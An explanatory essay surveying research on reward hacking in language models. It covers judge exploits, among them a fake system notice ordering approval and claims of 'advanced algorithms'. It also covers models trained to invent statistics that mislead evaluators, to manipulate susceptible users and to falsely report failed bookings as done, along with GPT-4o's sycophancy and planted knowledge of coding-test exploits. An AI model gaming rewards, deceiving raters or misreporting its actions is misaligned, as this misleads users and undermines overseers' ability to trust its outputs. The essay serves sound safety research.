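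The psychology of human judgment gives no reason to expect a judge to accept a colon as the solution to a math problem. The model probably didn't need a theory to find this exploit. Solutions often begin with phrases like "Thought process:", so a response that stopped there would have been enough to earn the first reward.

The exploit in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) looks more like persuasion. The developers trained a model to predict what a computer environment would return after an action, and a judge scored the predictions. The model learned to raise its scores by inserting reassurances, such as that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. The developers countered this by basing part of the reward on fixed rules, which such wording can't influence.

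These cases show that a model can learn an exploit during training even if researchers didn't plant one. But they come from runs in which something went visibly wrong, so they are weak evidence about how often this happens or which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit.

### Which exploit comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on math problems with whole-number answers. A judge received each answer along with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked whether the answers were correct, but the model never received its results.

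The researchers tracked 14 patterns that some judges wrongly accept, including a lone opening brace, the phrase "Thought process:", and a fake system notice with an order to approve the answer. Another is fairly close to an appeal to authority: "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct."

For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses in each step to get the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. A pattern that makes up 2% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts half the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 2.56. The researchers predicted that the pattern with the highest exposure would be exploited first.

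Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses contained any of these patterns, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 exploits per step. To make the patterns more frequent, the researchers finetuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and together they made up about a quarter. In three control runs without the added patterns, no exploit became common within 300 steps.

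The results therefore describe what happens once a model already produces an exploit at a noticeable rate, not how it would start to. The seeding gave the model a habit of producing a lone brace without explaining why a judge would accept it, and in many runs the habit was enough for training to reinforce.

Of the 36 main runs, 33 used seeded models, and these 33 included seven different judges. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of test answers that contained it and were wrong but that the judge still accepted. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests, which happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is how often the model produced the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The first pattern exploited was the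 one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it was neither.

The 12 successes are not fully independent, because the runs started from only three finetuned models. The judge's error rate was also nearly as good as exposure at the slightly different task of distinguishing patterns that training exploited from those it didn't, scoring 0.937 to exposure's 0.974 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Exposure has a clearer advantage when there are several flaws that training could exploit first.

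A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model would learn to exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on the trained model's ordinary answers, while the model it was built from, also used as a judge, scored 93.3%. But the first judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the second on only 13%. On hard problems, the model being trained learned to exploit the first judge in all three runs and the second in only one.

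Lyu and colleagues then ran a more demanding test with only two seeded patterns at a time. In two of these runs, the model claimed to have used its advanced algorithms in about 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted the claim 61% of the time. In the rival pattern, the model declared the answer correct and provable by certain theorems. The judge accepted this declaration 90% of the time, but it appeared in only about 0.5% of responses. The claim about algorithms had the higher exposure, and the model exploited it first, at step 60 in one run and step 50 in the other. In the other four runs, the model also exploited the pattern with higher exposure first.

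The first exploit does not always last. In one of the two runs, the rival exploit took hold at step 70 and had replaced the claim about algorithms by step 300. This can happen because GRPO compares responses within a group. When one exploit fills most of a group, the group's average approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In the other run, the rival had disappeared from the model's responses by then, so GRPO could not reinforce it.

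Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy ones, which it solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 failed to spread. GRPO's scoring again suggests a reason. If a judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An exploit has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only accepted response in its group, compared with 0.7 if it is one of five. Early in training, an accepted exploit on a hard problem was worth about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem. A model that often fails at its task therefore gains more from fooling the judge. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap.

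### How long an exploit takes to catch on

Exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they took hold. If an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the wait. Lyu and colleagues found almost exactly this relationship. Their fitted formula for the step t at which a pattern with exposure x takes hold is

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x.

The judge accepts the claim about advanced algorithms 61% of the time. For an exploit with that acceptance rate, a propensity of 2% means an exposure of 3.1, and the formula gives about 87 steps. A propensity of 0.1% means an exposure of 0.16 and about 1,900 steps, more than six times the length of these runs.

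The estimate for 2% seems reasonable, if a little high, since the two real runs near that rate took 50 and 60 steps. The estimate for 0.1% is much less certain. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to take hold in any run, so there is no data to support the formula near 0.16. All six two-pattern runs also finished at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. With the same ratios, the 0.1% exploit would take 1,200 to 1,400 steps. But seeded patterns tended to fade unless the judge rewarded them, so a rare one might disappear before the judge had rewarded it enough.

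Human preferences would probably take longer to exploit than these judges. In the runs with the claim about algorithms, the judge accepted 21% to 22% of the starting policy's ordinary responses, so an exploit accepted 61% of the time has an average advantage of about one standard deviation. If a reward model's scores for answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 1, "experts agree", with a Δ of 0.24, would have an average advantage of about 0.24 standard deviations. That is about a quarter as much, so the wait might be about four times as long, or some 350 steps at a propensity of 2%. This is a rough guess, because it applies a result from math problems to a very different kind of reward.

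Lyu and colleagues also used no penalty for leaving the starting policy. Without one, an exploit that keeps earning above-average scores can take over completely. Their experiment can therefore show which exploit spreads first and how soon, but it does not test the amplification formula. With a penalty, propensity would also affect the end point. In the earlier example, at β = 0.05, raising the propensity from 0.1% to 2% raises the final share from 11% to 72%.

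If knowing about a bias made a model twenty times as likely to exploit it, that knowledge could determine whether the exploit appears early in a training run or not at all. But a writing habit that made the exploit equally likely would have the same effect.

### Biases built into a judge

The patterns in that experiment are not much like ordinary writing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that a human reader might plausibly have, though it too uses automatic judges. Its test environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One scores a response against a list of criteria for the task. The other checks only for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the score if the feature is there. Because the researchers recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the model began to get the bonus without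 giving better answers.

Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. Each run rewarded one of four features: particular words, a kindly tone, praise of the response itself, or a fixed three-part format. The rewarded words were forms of "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.

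In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked the model 300 times to produce each feature. The table compares its success with the training step at which exploitation began. The number in brackets is an odds ratio.

| Rewarded feature | Produced on request | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 100% | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Kindly tone | 98.67% | not exploited | 68 (1.02) |
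| Self-praise | 95% | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |
| Fixed format | 66% | 301 (0.86) | not exploited |

The onset is the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature both passed fixed thresholds. Other reasonable thresholds would change most of these figures only slightly, but could put the onset for format anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

How well the model could produce a feature on request poorly predicted when it would start exploiting that feature in training. When asked, it could praise its own answers 95% of the time, yet it took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting self-praise on either set of tasks. It was much worse at producing the fixed format but exploited it earlier than self-praise on VerInstruct. It could produce the kindly tone almost perfectly, and exploited it by step 68 on medical questions but never on VerInstruct.

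Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in timing to how strongly each feature correlates with good answers early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a successful response contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful responses and 32% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.25/0.47, or about 0.53. Training the model to do the task well pushes the feature up when the ratio is above 1 and down when it is below 1, while the bonus pushes it up in both cases.

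In the six runs with exploitation, onset was mostly later when the odds ratio was lower. But six runs are very few, and the pattern depends partly on how the ratio is measured. The main figures use the first 60 steps of training. Over the first 30, the ratio was 1.01 for the fixed format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for the favored words on HealthBench, but exploitation of the words still began about 200 steps earlier. In repeats of these two runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format had the higher ratio and the later onset at both bonus sizes, even when the ratio was measured over 60 steps. These results fit poorly with the researchers' claim that their explanation holds for every size of bonus.

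The model's propensity to produce the rewarded feature may explain the timing better. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time, though they did not test this. A warm closing suits medical advice but not many of the tasks in VerInstruct. Since the second judge looks specifically for the rewarded feature, exposure would depend mainly on how often the model produces it unasked.

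A larger bonus also brought the onset forward, though by less than one might expect. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the favored words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the format on VerInstruct. The effect may be limited partly because GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group, which a larger bonus also increases.

The model's ability to produce a feature seems to have mattered more after exploitation began. On HealthBench, the share of responses containing the favored words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share using the fixed format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus barely changed this. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the difficulty of producing the format, which fits with the model succeeding 66% of the time when asked to produce it.

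Exploitation also lowered performance on the HealthBench test. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

Separating thinking of a tactic from carrying it out helps to interpret the result for tone. The model's success on request suggests that it would have had little trouble using the tactic on VerInstruct, but it had no reason to try. The success rate may overstate how readily it would have used the tactic unasked, because following an instruction differs somewhat from acting on one's own idea. Still, a model that knew about the bonus might well have earned it from the first step. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but one way to do so would be to give a model this knowledge before training.

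## What models have learned from the errors of human raters

A human rater's bias can change a model only if several conditions are met. Suppose some raters are impressed by the phrase "experts agree" in an answer about rinsing rice. The phrase has to change their ratings, and the effect has to remain after developers pool many raters' choices. The reward model then has to learn to score answers containing the phrase higher. The bias also has to be one that a response can trigger, because feedback training changes only what the model writes.

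### From a rater's error to a higher score

A bias found in psychology experiments need not affect ratings, because comparing two chatbot answers is a different task from, for example, guessing how many African countries belong to the United Nations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists biases that could affect raters, including risk aversion, a tendency to agree, and giving extra weight to the first or last thing seen. It treats their effect on ratings as likely rather than established.

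Ratings depend on who gives them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from existing data. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training based on human ratings.) This changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also warn that reward models may learn framing effects, but the framing research they cite, including Tversky and Kahneman's, concerns decisions in general.

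Pooling many ratings removes some errors. Suppose that raters prefer the version with "experts agree" with probability p, and that a random share ε of all choices come out reversed by mistake. The recorded preference is then

p + ε(1 − 2p).

If p is 56% and ε is 10%, the recorded preference is 54.8%. Random mistakes pull every preference towards 50%, so they weaken a bias but don't remove it. Pooling the ratings also hides which raters have the bias. The pooled preference is 56% if every rater leans slightly towards the phrase, but also if 12% of raters always choose it and the rest choose at random.

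Random mistakes can also make a reward model rely more on superficial features. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human preferences after reversing some of the choices at random. With 10% reversed, a small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half reversed, the data no longer showed what people preferred and so did not favor long answers, but the model's scores were more strongly correlated with length than before (0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original data, though the two figures use different correlation coefficients).

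Mistaken choices changed the small model's preferences more when the two answers had close scores. Wu reversed 30% of the choices, either on the pairs with the largest difference in score or on those with the smallest. The model's preferences flipped in 23% of cases when the reversals were on the clear pairs and in 40% when they were on the close ones. A needless phrase would probably have the most influence on close pairs, because little else separates the two answers.

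In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how bias in simulated ratings affects the trained model. They took questions about 29 biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark and paired the least biased answer to each with the most biased one. Their simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. After training on these preferences, a Mistral model gave the unbiased answer to 1.8% of new questions, down from 42.4%. When the simulated raters were evenly split, the trained model gave the unbiased answer to 47.9%. Training turned a three-to-one preference into something close to a uniform one, as the amplification formula would suggest.

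The trained model did not exploit anyone, however. Horter and colleagues give the example of a famous problem in which people read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the combination can't be more likely. A rater who makes this mistake will reward an answer that makes it too. Such an answer matches an error the rater would have made anyway, whereas an invented statistic can cause an error.

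Horter and colleagues also used a model's knowledge of biases to protect training from them. A second Mistral model judged which answer in each pair was more biased, and the reward model gave less weight to choices that favored the biased answer. The share of unbiased answers after training rose to 67.6%. The improvement exceeded 80 percentage points for biases the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but was at most one point where its accuracy was below 55%. The judge needed 20 labeled examples of each bias because, for some biases, it systematically picked the wrong answer.

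### Which biases a response can trigger

Suppose that raters choose the first answer they see 60% of the time. If developers randomize the order, each answer is equally likely to appear first or second, so its average chance of being chosen is (60% + 40%) / 2, or 50%. The bias adds noise, but a model can't learn to exploit it, because nothing in an answer determines its position.

Other errors come from the rating process. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice in 91% of these cases. A chatbot's answer can't cause this error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible and testable hypothesis, that raters' working conditions could distort their choices. An answer can't change a rater's pay or shift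 length either, though a long or confusing one can use up the time available for checking.

The table sorts the main cases by whether a response could trigger the error.

| Source of the error | Can a response trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | No |
| Wording of the rating instructions | No |
| Fatigue and time pressure | Only partly, by being long or hard to check |
| Authority effect | Yes, by citing an expert, an institution or a study |
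| Framing effect | Yes, by choosing how to describe an outcome |
| Anchoring | Yes, by stating a number before the one the rater has to judge |
| Trust in confident wording | Yes |
| Liking for agreement | Yes, if the conversation reveals what the rater thinks |

The order of information in a response can affect how strongly a number anchors the reader's estimate. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment, with 312 recruits, in which a number (the anchor) appeared either before or after the information needed for an estimate. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower ratio means a stronger pull towards the anchor. The ratio averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the reported Cohen's d is 0.52 but the reported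 averages and standard deviations give about 0.79.

An answer that mentions agencies charging $5,000 before recommending $800 for a logo therefore puts the numbers in the more effective order. But people in the experiment made estimates rather than rating answers. An anchor raises a rating only if it makes the answer look better, as the $5,000 might by making $800 seem modest. An irrelevant number that shifted the rater's own estimate away from $800 would lower the rating.

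### Confident wording

The clearest evidence that wording affects raters is about confident wording, which is related to the authority effect but doesn't require naming an authority. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. The models had hidden instructions to respond either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Paid raters then checked the outputs for errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

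| Wording | Factual errors found by raters | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters flagged factual errors about one-eleventh as often as the researchers did in assertive outputs, but more than half as often in cautious ones. The researchers checked 300 outputs for each type of error, or about 60 for each of five kinds of wording if they divided them evenly. In that case, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs, too few to establish that assertive outputs contained more errors. The gap between raters and researchers is far too large for the small sample to explain, although the researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

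Separate raters scored the outputs for overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the outputs seemed. Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show how much assertiveness raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues also found that asking raters to check for particular errors changed their overall scores. That effect comes from the rating instructions, so a model can't exploit it by changing its responses.

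There is preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. At a given quality score, Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models, which had not been trained this way. But the models also differed in many other ways.

If training does have this effect, the model needs no concept of confidence or of the rater, because its ordinary responses already vary in how much they hedge. The models in this experiment wrote assertively because they were explicitly instructed to, so their outputs don't show that they had learned to do so for higher ratings.

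### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model on feedback affected people's judgments of its outputs. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question, chose one of two possible answers, and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. The reading answers were judged by 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, who had three minutes for each, and the programs by 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

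For the reading task, the researchers trained the model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments for this kind of question, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbot answers. With the first, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With the second, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are percentage points. The models barely improved at either task.

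The evaluators didn't simply try less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Wen and colleagues also trained models to give answers that were actually correct, and when these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. The flawed reward is therefore a much more likely cause of the misleading answers than reinforcement learning in general.

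The trained reading model gave more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. It invented statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support its choice, and kept its argument consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations that included researchers' names and large sums of money. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. This is close to the authority effect. However, Wen and colleagues only give examples of the tactics and do not report how often each occurred.

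The original model already invented evidence, though people found that evidence less convincing and sometimes irrelevant. Training could therefore have selected the more persuasive inventions without the model knowing why people trust statistics.

The programming results are even weaker evidence that the model has a concept of the rater. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Their evaluators relied on similar tests, and incorrect programs from the trained model often passed every test an evaluator wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated loops, which made evaluators depend even more on testing.

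Nobody read the programs during training, so the reward could not have taught the model that unreadable code confuses people. The model might have inferred this from what it had learned about programmers, but a simpler explanation is that training on simple tests favored messy programs that happened to pass them. Code adapted to those tests then misled the human evaluators.

### Singling out susceptible users

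A model usually has no information about which paid rater will score its answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model can therefore exploit only errors that raise scores on average across all raters. When developers instead use feedback from the user, such as a thumbs-up, the rater is the person in the conversation, and the model can adapt to what that person has written.

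Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that had received especially positive or negative feedback, mostly from another copy of the same model acting as the user. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges, such as the urge to take drugs. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while treating the rest appropriately.

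A tactic used on everybody would have failed. Suppose encouragement gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone would lower the average score by 0.96 points, while encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.02. A model would need this kind of targeting to describe options as losses only to cautious raters.

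A model can apparently learn to target susceptible users by responding to whatever sign reliably accompanies the reward, so targeting may not show that the model understood them. In the first version of the experiment, the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or overdependent, but the results were similar when the descriptions did not imply gullibility. The adversary in the game with two squares learned to respond to people's clicks in the same way.

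The researchers also let a trained model reason privately before replying. With susceptible users, the reasoning often included proposals to manipulate them, usually supposedly for their own good. In rare cases it included openly harmful motives. The researchers compared versions of the same user and found that the reasoning changed with the user's traits.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a model using knowledge of a rater, but Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces a model's answer. They also trained the model without this reasoning step and added it only afterwards, so the model had already learned the harmful behavior without writing out any thoughts about its users. The reasoning may have been a justification for a habit it already had.

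Other behavior in the study exploited missing information rather than a cognitive bias. The model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed. Users could not see the error, so even a perfectly rational one might have given the lie a thumbs-up. After the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the trained model instead tried to talk users out of traveling.

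### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

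The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. In an earlier statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

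OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but had no specific test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The trial with users relied partly on the same kind of judgment as the new reward, so a preference for agreement could raise the model's score in training and then make the updated model look better in the trial.

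This is the best real-world case of user feedback contributing to an unwanted behavior, though OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. The model also needed very little information about the rater. Users often reveal their opinions in their questions, and a model can agree with an opinion without knowing that people enjoy agreement. Memory could supply more opinions to agree with, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

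### How knowledge would show itself

Training can make a model write longer answers, sound more confident and agree more often, even if the model does no reasoning about people. Changes in behavior that past rewards could not explain would be better evidence that a model used knowledge of its rater.

A model's written reasoning about its rater would be useful evidence if it appeared while the model was still learning the exploit. Researchers could remove those sentences, or replace them with false information, and let the model continue. If the model wrote that its rater was impressed by statistics and then invented one, changing "impressed by" to "suspicious of" should make it less likely to invent one. If the invented statistic appeared just as often, the reasoning probably had little effect.

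Researchers could also change what the model is told about the person who will rate its answer. For the reading task, they might say that the evaluator has an hour instead of three minutes. A model that invents quotations because the evaluator lacks time to check them should then invent fewer, while one that does so out of habit would be more likely to continue. A change in style alone would be weak evidence of exploitation, because models also learn from ordinary text that writers adapt to their readers. The most informative result would be a tactic that suited an unfamiliar kind of rater on the first attempt, before any reward had linked the tactic to that kind of rater.

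A model might discover an exploit by reasoning and later use it without reasoning. Suppose that early in training it writes that people trust experts and then adds "experts agree" to its answer. Training reinforces both, but only the phrase is needed for a high score. By the end, the model might produce the phrase automatically. Researchers who examined only the finished model would see a verbal habit, even though the model first used the phrase because it knew that people trust experts.

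## Giving a model the knowledge before training it

After an idea has led a model to learn a habit in training, the finished model may show no sign of the idea. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what a model knows before they train it. They usually do this with synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, forum posts and research papers that treat some claim as true, and the researchers train the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents normally contain no examples of the behavior they are studying, so the model has to infer how to act on the claim.

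The experiments below concern automatic graders, coding loopholes and documents about a model's own conduct. None of them involves human raters, and a limited search found no experiment that gave a model knowledge of a human rater's bias.

### Acting on a fact that is not in the prompt

Out-of-context reasoning means using something learned in training that is not in the prompt. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested it with seven invented chatbots. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answers in German. They then had the model answer an English question as Pangolin. The model had never seen an answer from Pangolin and could not write out any reasoning first, so it had to recall the description and act on it.

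The largest GPT-3 model did the right task in at most 6% of tests after finetuning on 300 identical copies of each description, compared with 2% before finetuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. It reached 17% when finetuned on 300 different wordings of each description. Even the smallest models learned to state the descriptions almost perfectly when asked, so acting on a description was much harder than recalling it. In a harder version of the test, where the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot and the model had to combine facts from two documents, the best score was 9%.

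Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, tested whether statements in the training data affect a model's behavior when they conflict with the pattern in its training examples. They finetuned a small Llama 2 chat model on conversations in which it refused medical questions but helped with broken objects. They added statements that it should answer questions about certain body parts, none of which came up in the conversations. On average, such statements shifted the log-odds of a helpful reply by 0.58 in the intended direction. Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise from 1% to 3%, but it would raise 1% only to about 1.8%. In a separate task, the effect of statements grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

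These models are several generations old, and a current model that reasons before answering would probably do better. But even a shift of 0.58 before feedback training could matter, because it multiplies the odds of a behavior by about 1.8. Under the amplification formula, the odds after training would also be about 1.8 times as high.

### A hidden bonus for German

Berglund and colleagues also ran an early version of the test that the question calls for, in which two models differ in one piece of knowledge and then go through the same reinforcement learning. They finetuned two copies of LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions but removed every description of Pangolin from one copy's data. They then asked both copies, in English, to write a movie review as Pangolin. The reward was

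sentiment + 10 × German,

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and German is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise.

Averaged over 50 runs, the informed copy wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 updates and earned a reward of 9.16. The uninformed copy learned to write more positive reviews, but its reward leveled off at about 0.94. It never discovered the bonus because it had no reason to answer an English request in German, so training had no German answers to reinforce.

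The descriptions never mentioned the bonus. They made German a natural choice for Pangolin, so the model presumably wrote some German reviews because it was acting as Pangolin, and the reward then reinforced them. Knowledge can therefore help a model find an exploit even when it isn't about the reward or the rater. The finetuning data also included sample answers from three other chatbots, which may have taught the model to behave as a description said it would.

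After training, the informed model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The model had needed the description of Pangolin to find the bonus, but its habit of answering in German no longer depended on that description.

### Documents about the model's own conduct

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The researchers generated two sets of documents. One describes Claude as caring about reward above all and exploiting its training whenever it can, while the other describes it as following the user's intent and never exploiting its training. Both sets used words like "reward" about equally often, so a difference between models trained on them should come from the documents' claims rather than their vocabulary.

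The test tasks invited exploits. For example, one asked for a persuasive review of a phone, which counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. Another model judged which responses were reward hacking, and some of the criteria were loose enough for a harmless answer to meet them. The table covers the largest model in an internal series and a Haiku model, a smaller version of Claude. In the table, "reward-seeking reasoning" means that the model's private notes showed it aiming for a high reward.

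| Measure | Before the documents | After "Claude exploits rewards" | After "Claude never does" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The pattern did not hold for every model. One model did not hack more after reading that Claude exploits rewards, and the smallest, which had trouble staying on task, did not hack less after reading that Claude never exploits them.

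In the largest model, both sets of documents increased reasoning about reward, but reward hacking rose with the set that said Claude reward hacks and fell with the set that said it doesn't. Reasoning about reward was evidently not enough to make the model exploit it.

Sycophancy followed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. Simulated users then described their backgrounds and political views before asking the models a political question. The model given documents about an exploitative Claude agreed with these users more often than the model given no documents, and the model given documents about an honest Claude agreed less often, though no human rated the answers.

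More realistic training removed most of the effect. Nearly all the added deception disappeared after either supervised training on good answers or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless ones. The model's attempts to tamper with the tests that graded its code, which had occurred in only 0.09% of cases, also disappeared. Some smaller, inconsistent differences in reward hacking and sycophancy remained. Developers usually combine both kinds of training, which would probably remove more of the effect.

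These documents describe how Claude behaves, whereas knowledge of a bias is about how raters behave. A model that reads that Claude exploits rewards can behave as described, just as a model can after reading that Pangolin speaks German. One of the planted facts, that Anthropic's training environments are vulnerable to reward hacking, does concern grading. But it didn't specify a particular weakness, and the researchers planted it with all the others, so its separate effect is unknown.

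In a small follow-up, Hu and colleagues trained several models in an environment that rewarded both exploits and honest solutions. Reward hacking increased in all of them. The models that had been given documents about an exploitative Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others, but the team does not report that these models exploited the environment more. The documents may have changed the models' reasoning about exploits more than how readily they learned them.

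### Planting knowledge of coding exploits

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute taught four open models about specific weaknesses in a grader. They generated about 70,000 documents on three ways to make a faulty program pass its tests and trained the models on them. The models were two sizes of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, from OpenAI.

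The models learned about the planted exploits and mentioned them in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for models that had not read the documents. But on coding problems with no hints in the prompt, they exploited the tests at a rate the researchers call extremely small, though models that had not read the documents never did so. Mild encouragement in the prompt raised the rate.

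Golechha and colleagues then trained each model twice by reinforcement learning, with the exploits available and still no hints. Both Olmo models reliably learned to exploit the tests, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers had to encourage exploration to get any model to learn. They sampled more responses to each problem and loosened the limit on how much a single update can raise the probability of an unlikely response. They also chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, which left the models little to gain from honest attempts.

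The difference between Olmo and GPT-OSS is hard to interpret because the Olmo models had been pretrained but not yet trained as assistants, while OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models extensively. That earlier training may have made GPT-OSS less willing to cheat, or made its responses too uniform to include a rare exploit.

The experiment also had no group that trained with the exploits available but without the documents. Its comparison group got the same training with the exploits disabled, which suits the researchers' main question, whether learning to cheat makes a model misbehave elsewhere. That comparison can't show that the Olmo models needed the documents. They probably did for these particular exploits, since models that had not read about them never used them.

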